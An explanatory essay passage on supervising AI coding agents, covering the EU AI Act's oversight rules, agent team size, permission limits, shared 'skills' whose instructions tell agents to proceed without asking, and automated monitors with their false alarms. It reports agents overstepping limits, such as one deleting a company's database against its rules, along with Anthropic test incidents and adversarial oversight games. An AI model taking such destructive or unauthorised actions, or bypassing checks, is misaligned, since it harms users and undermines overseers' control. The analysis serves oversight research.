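A supervisor should therefore look for checks that are much easier than the work. The developer may not be able to follow everything an advanced agent does to the shop's code, but a test that checks whether refunds match payments gives them a large advantage in checking its work. Lean gave mathematicians a similar advantage by verifying proofs they could never have read.

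No people took part in these games, and the researchers instructed the models to act as adversaries. The PocketOS agent wasn't trying to defeat anyone, so the percentages don't predict how often a supervisor will miss an ordinary accident. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the games are much simpler than real work.

Engels and colleagues also point out that a small chance of failure adds up over repeated attempts. If oversight works 99% of the time, it has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in 69 attempts. A supervisor with several agents could reach that number in a day.

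### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on the system too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to intervene and to override, reverse or disregard that output.

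Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The same regulation weakened organizations' duty to make sure that staff understand AI to a duty to take measures that support that understanding.

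The Act's list covers noticing problems, understanding the system and having the power to stop it. It does less to make anyone willing to stop a system when a deadline is near. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision. The Act may not even apply to cases like PocketOS, since maintaining a rental company's software probably doesn't count as a high-risk use.

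### Support, smaller teams, limits or monitors?

Mitchell and colleagues mainly want better support for overseers, as do Passi and Singh. Such support can help people understand what they approve and give them reasons to refuse, but it can't help anyone react within nine seconds. The displays that made traces easier to check also saved time, but they didn't clearly help people catch more errors.

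Others would keep agent teams small, as Davenport proposes. A supervisor with three agents can give each one more attention than a supervisor with thirty. *The CASE Framework* (2026) offers a mathematical argument that also seems to favor small teams. It holds that the variety of things agents might do multiplies with each new agent and tool while a person's capacity stays fixed, so that unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". The framework states this as a condition that oversight must meet:

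H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O).

Here H(O) is the variety of the oversight, H(A) is the variety of the agents' behavior, and H(A | O) is how much of that variety remains once one knows what the overseer is doing. In information theory, the right side can never exceed the left, so every overseer meets the condition, even one who does nothing. The condition therefore can't show that oversight fails.

The worry behind the inequality is still reasonable. The main objection to small teams is that limiting the number of agents would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database or any of Anthropic's incidents, where the agents' access mattered more than their number. A single agent deleted the database, and each of Anthropic's incidents involved one agent working alone.

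That is a reason to limit what agents may do without asking. An access key with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS even if nobody was watching and the agent ignored its rules. I think such limits are the best protection a lone supervisor has against actions that can't be undone.

The main weakness of setting limits on agents is that many limits exist only as written instructions, which other instructions can cancel. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) examined 1.53 million "skills", reusable sets of instructions that people share and agents load when a task requires them. About one in 17 contained a line that loosened oversight, such as telling the agent to proceed without asking. In a hand-checked sample, 70.1% of these lines applied in all circumstances. Most were probably there for convenience. A developer who installs such a skill may never read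 the line that removes a safeguard they rely on.

Sanko and Tian counted skills in public collections but didn't measure how often agents use them or what damage follows. Their results are a reason to enforce limits through permissions, which don't depend on the agent following instructions. Permissions can fail too, as Anthropic found when it relied on a supposedly sealed test environment. The company now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every test and to state what is off limits.

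Automated monitors can catch dangerous actions that nobody thought to prohibit, and they work as fast as the agents. Anthropic's new monitor for its own tests blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic checked its monitors against the three incidents it had studied in depth, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. The safeguard in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Another new type of monitor, which reviews records afterward, would have missed the PyPI incident.

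Someone still has to review the alarms. If a monitor had flagged all six runs behind the first three incidents and just 1% of the harmless ones, people would have faced about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for each real one. In a later search of 481 million records, Anthropic's first filter flagged 9.2 million, and the company had Claude review those because people couldn't.

People who see mostly false alarms learn to expect them. In checks on the tasks it uses to train models, Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. The company doesn't say whether the reviewers misunderstood the warnings or were reluctant to hold up the work. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss, which will catch more real problems but also stop more work that was fine.
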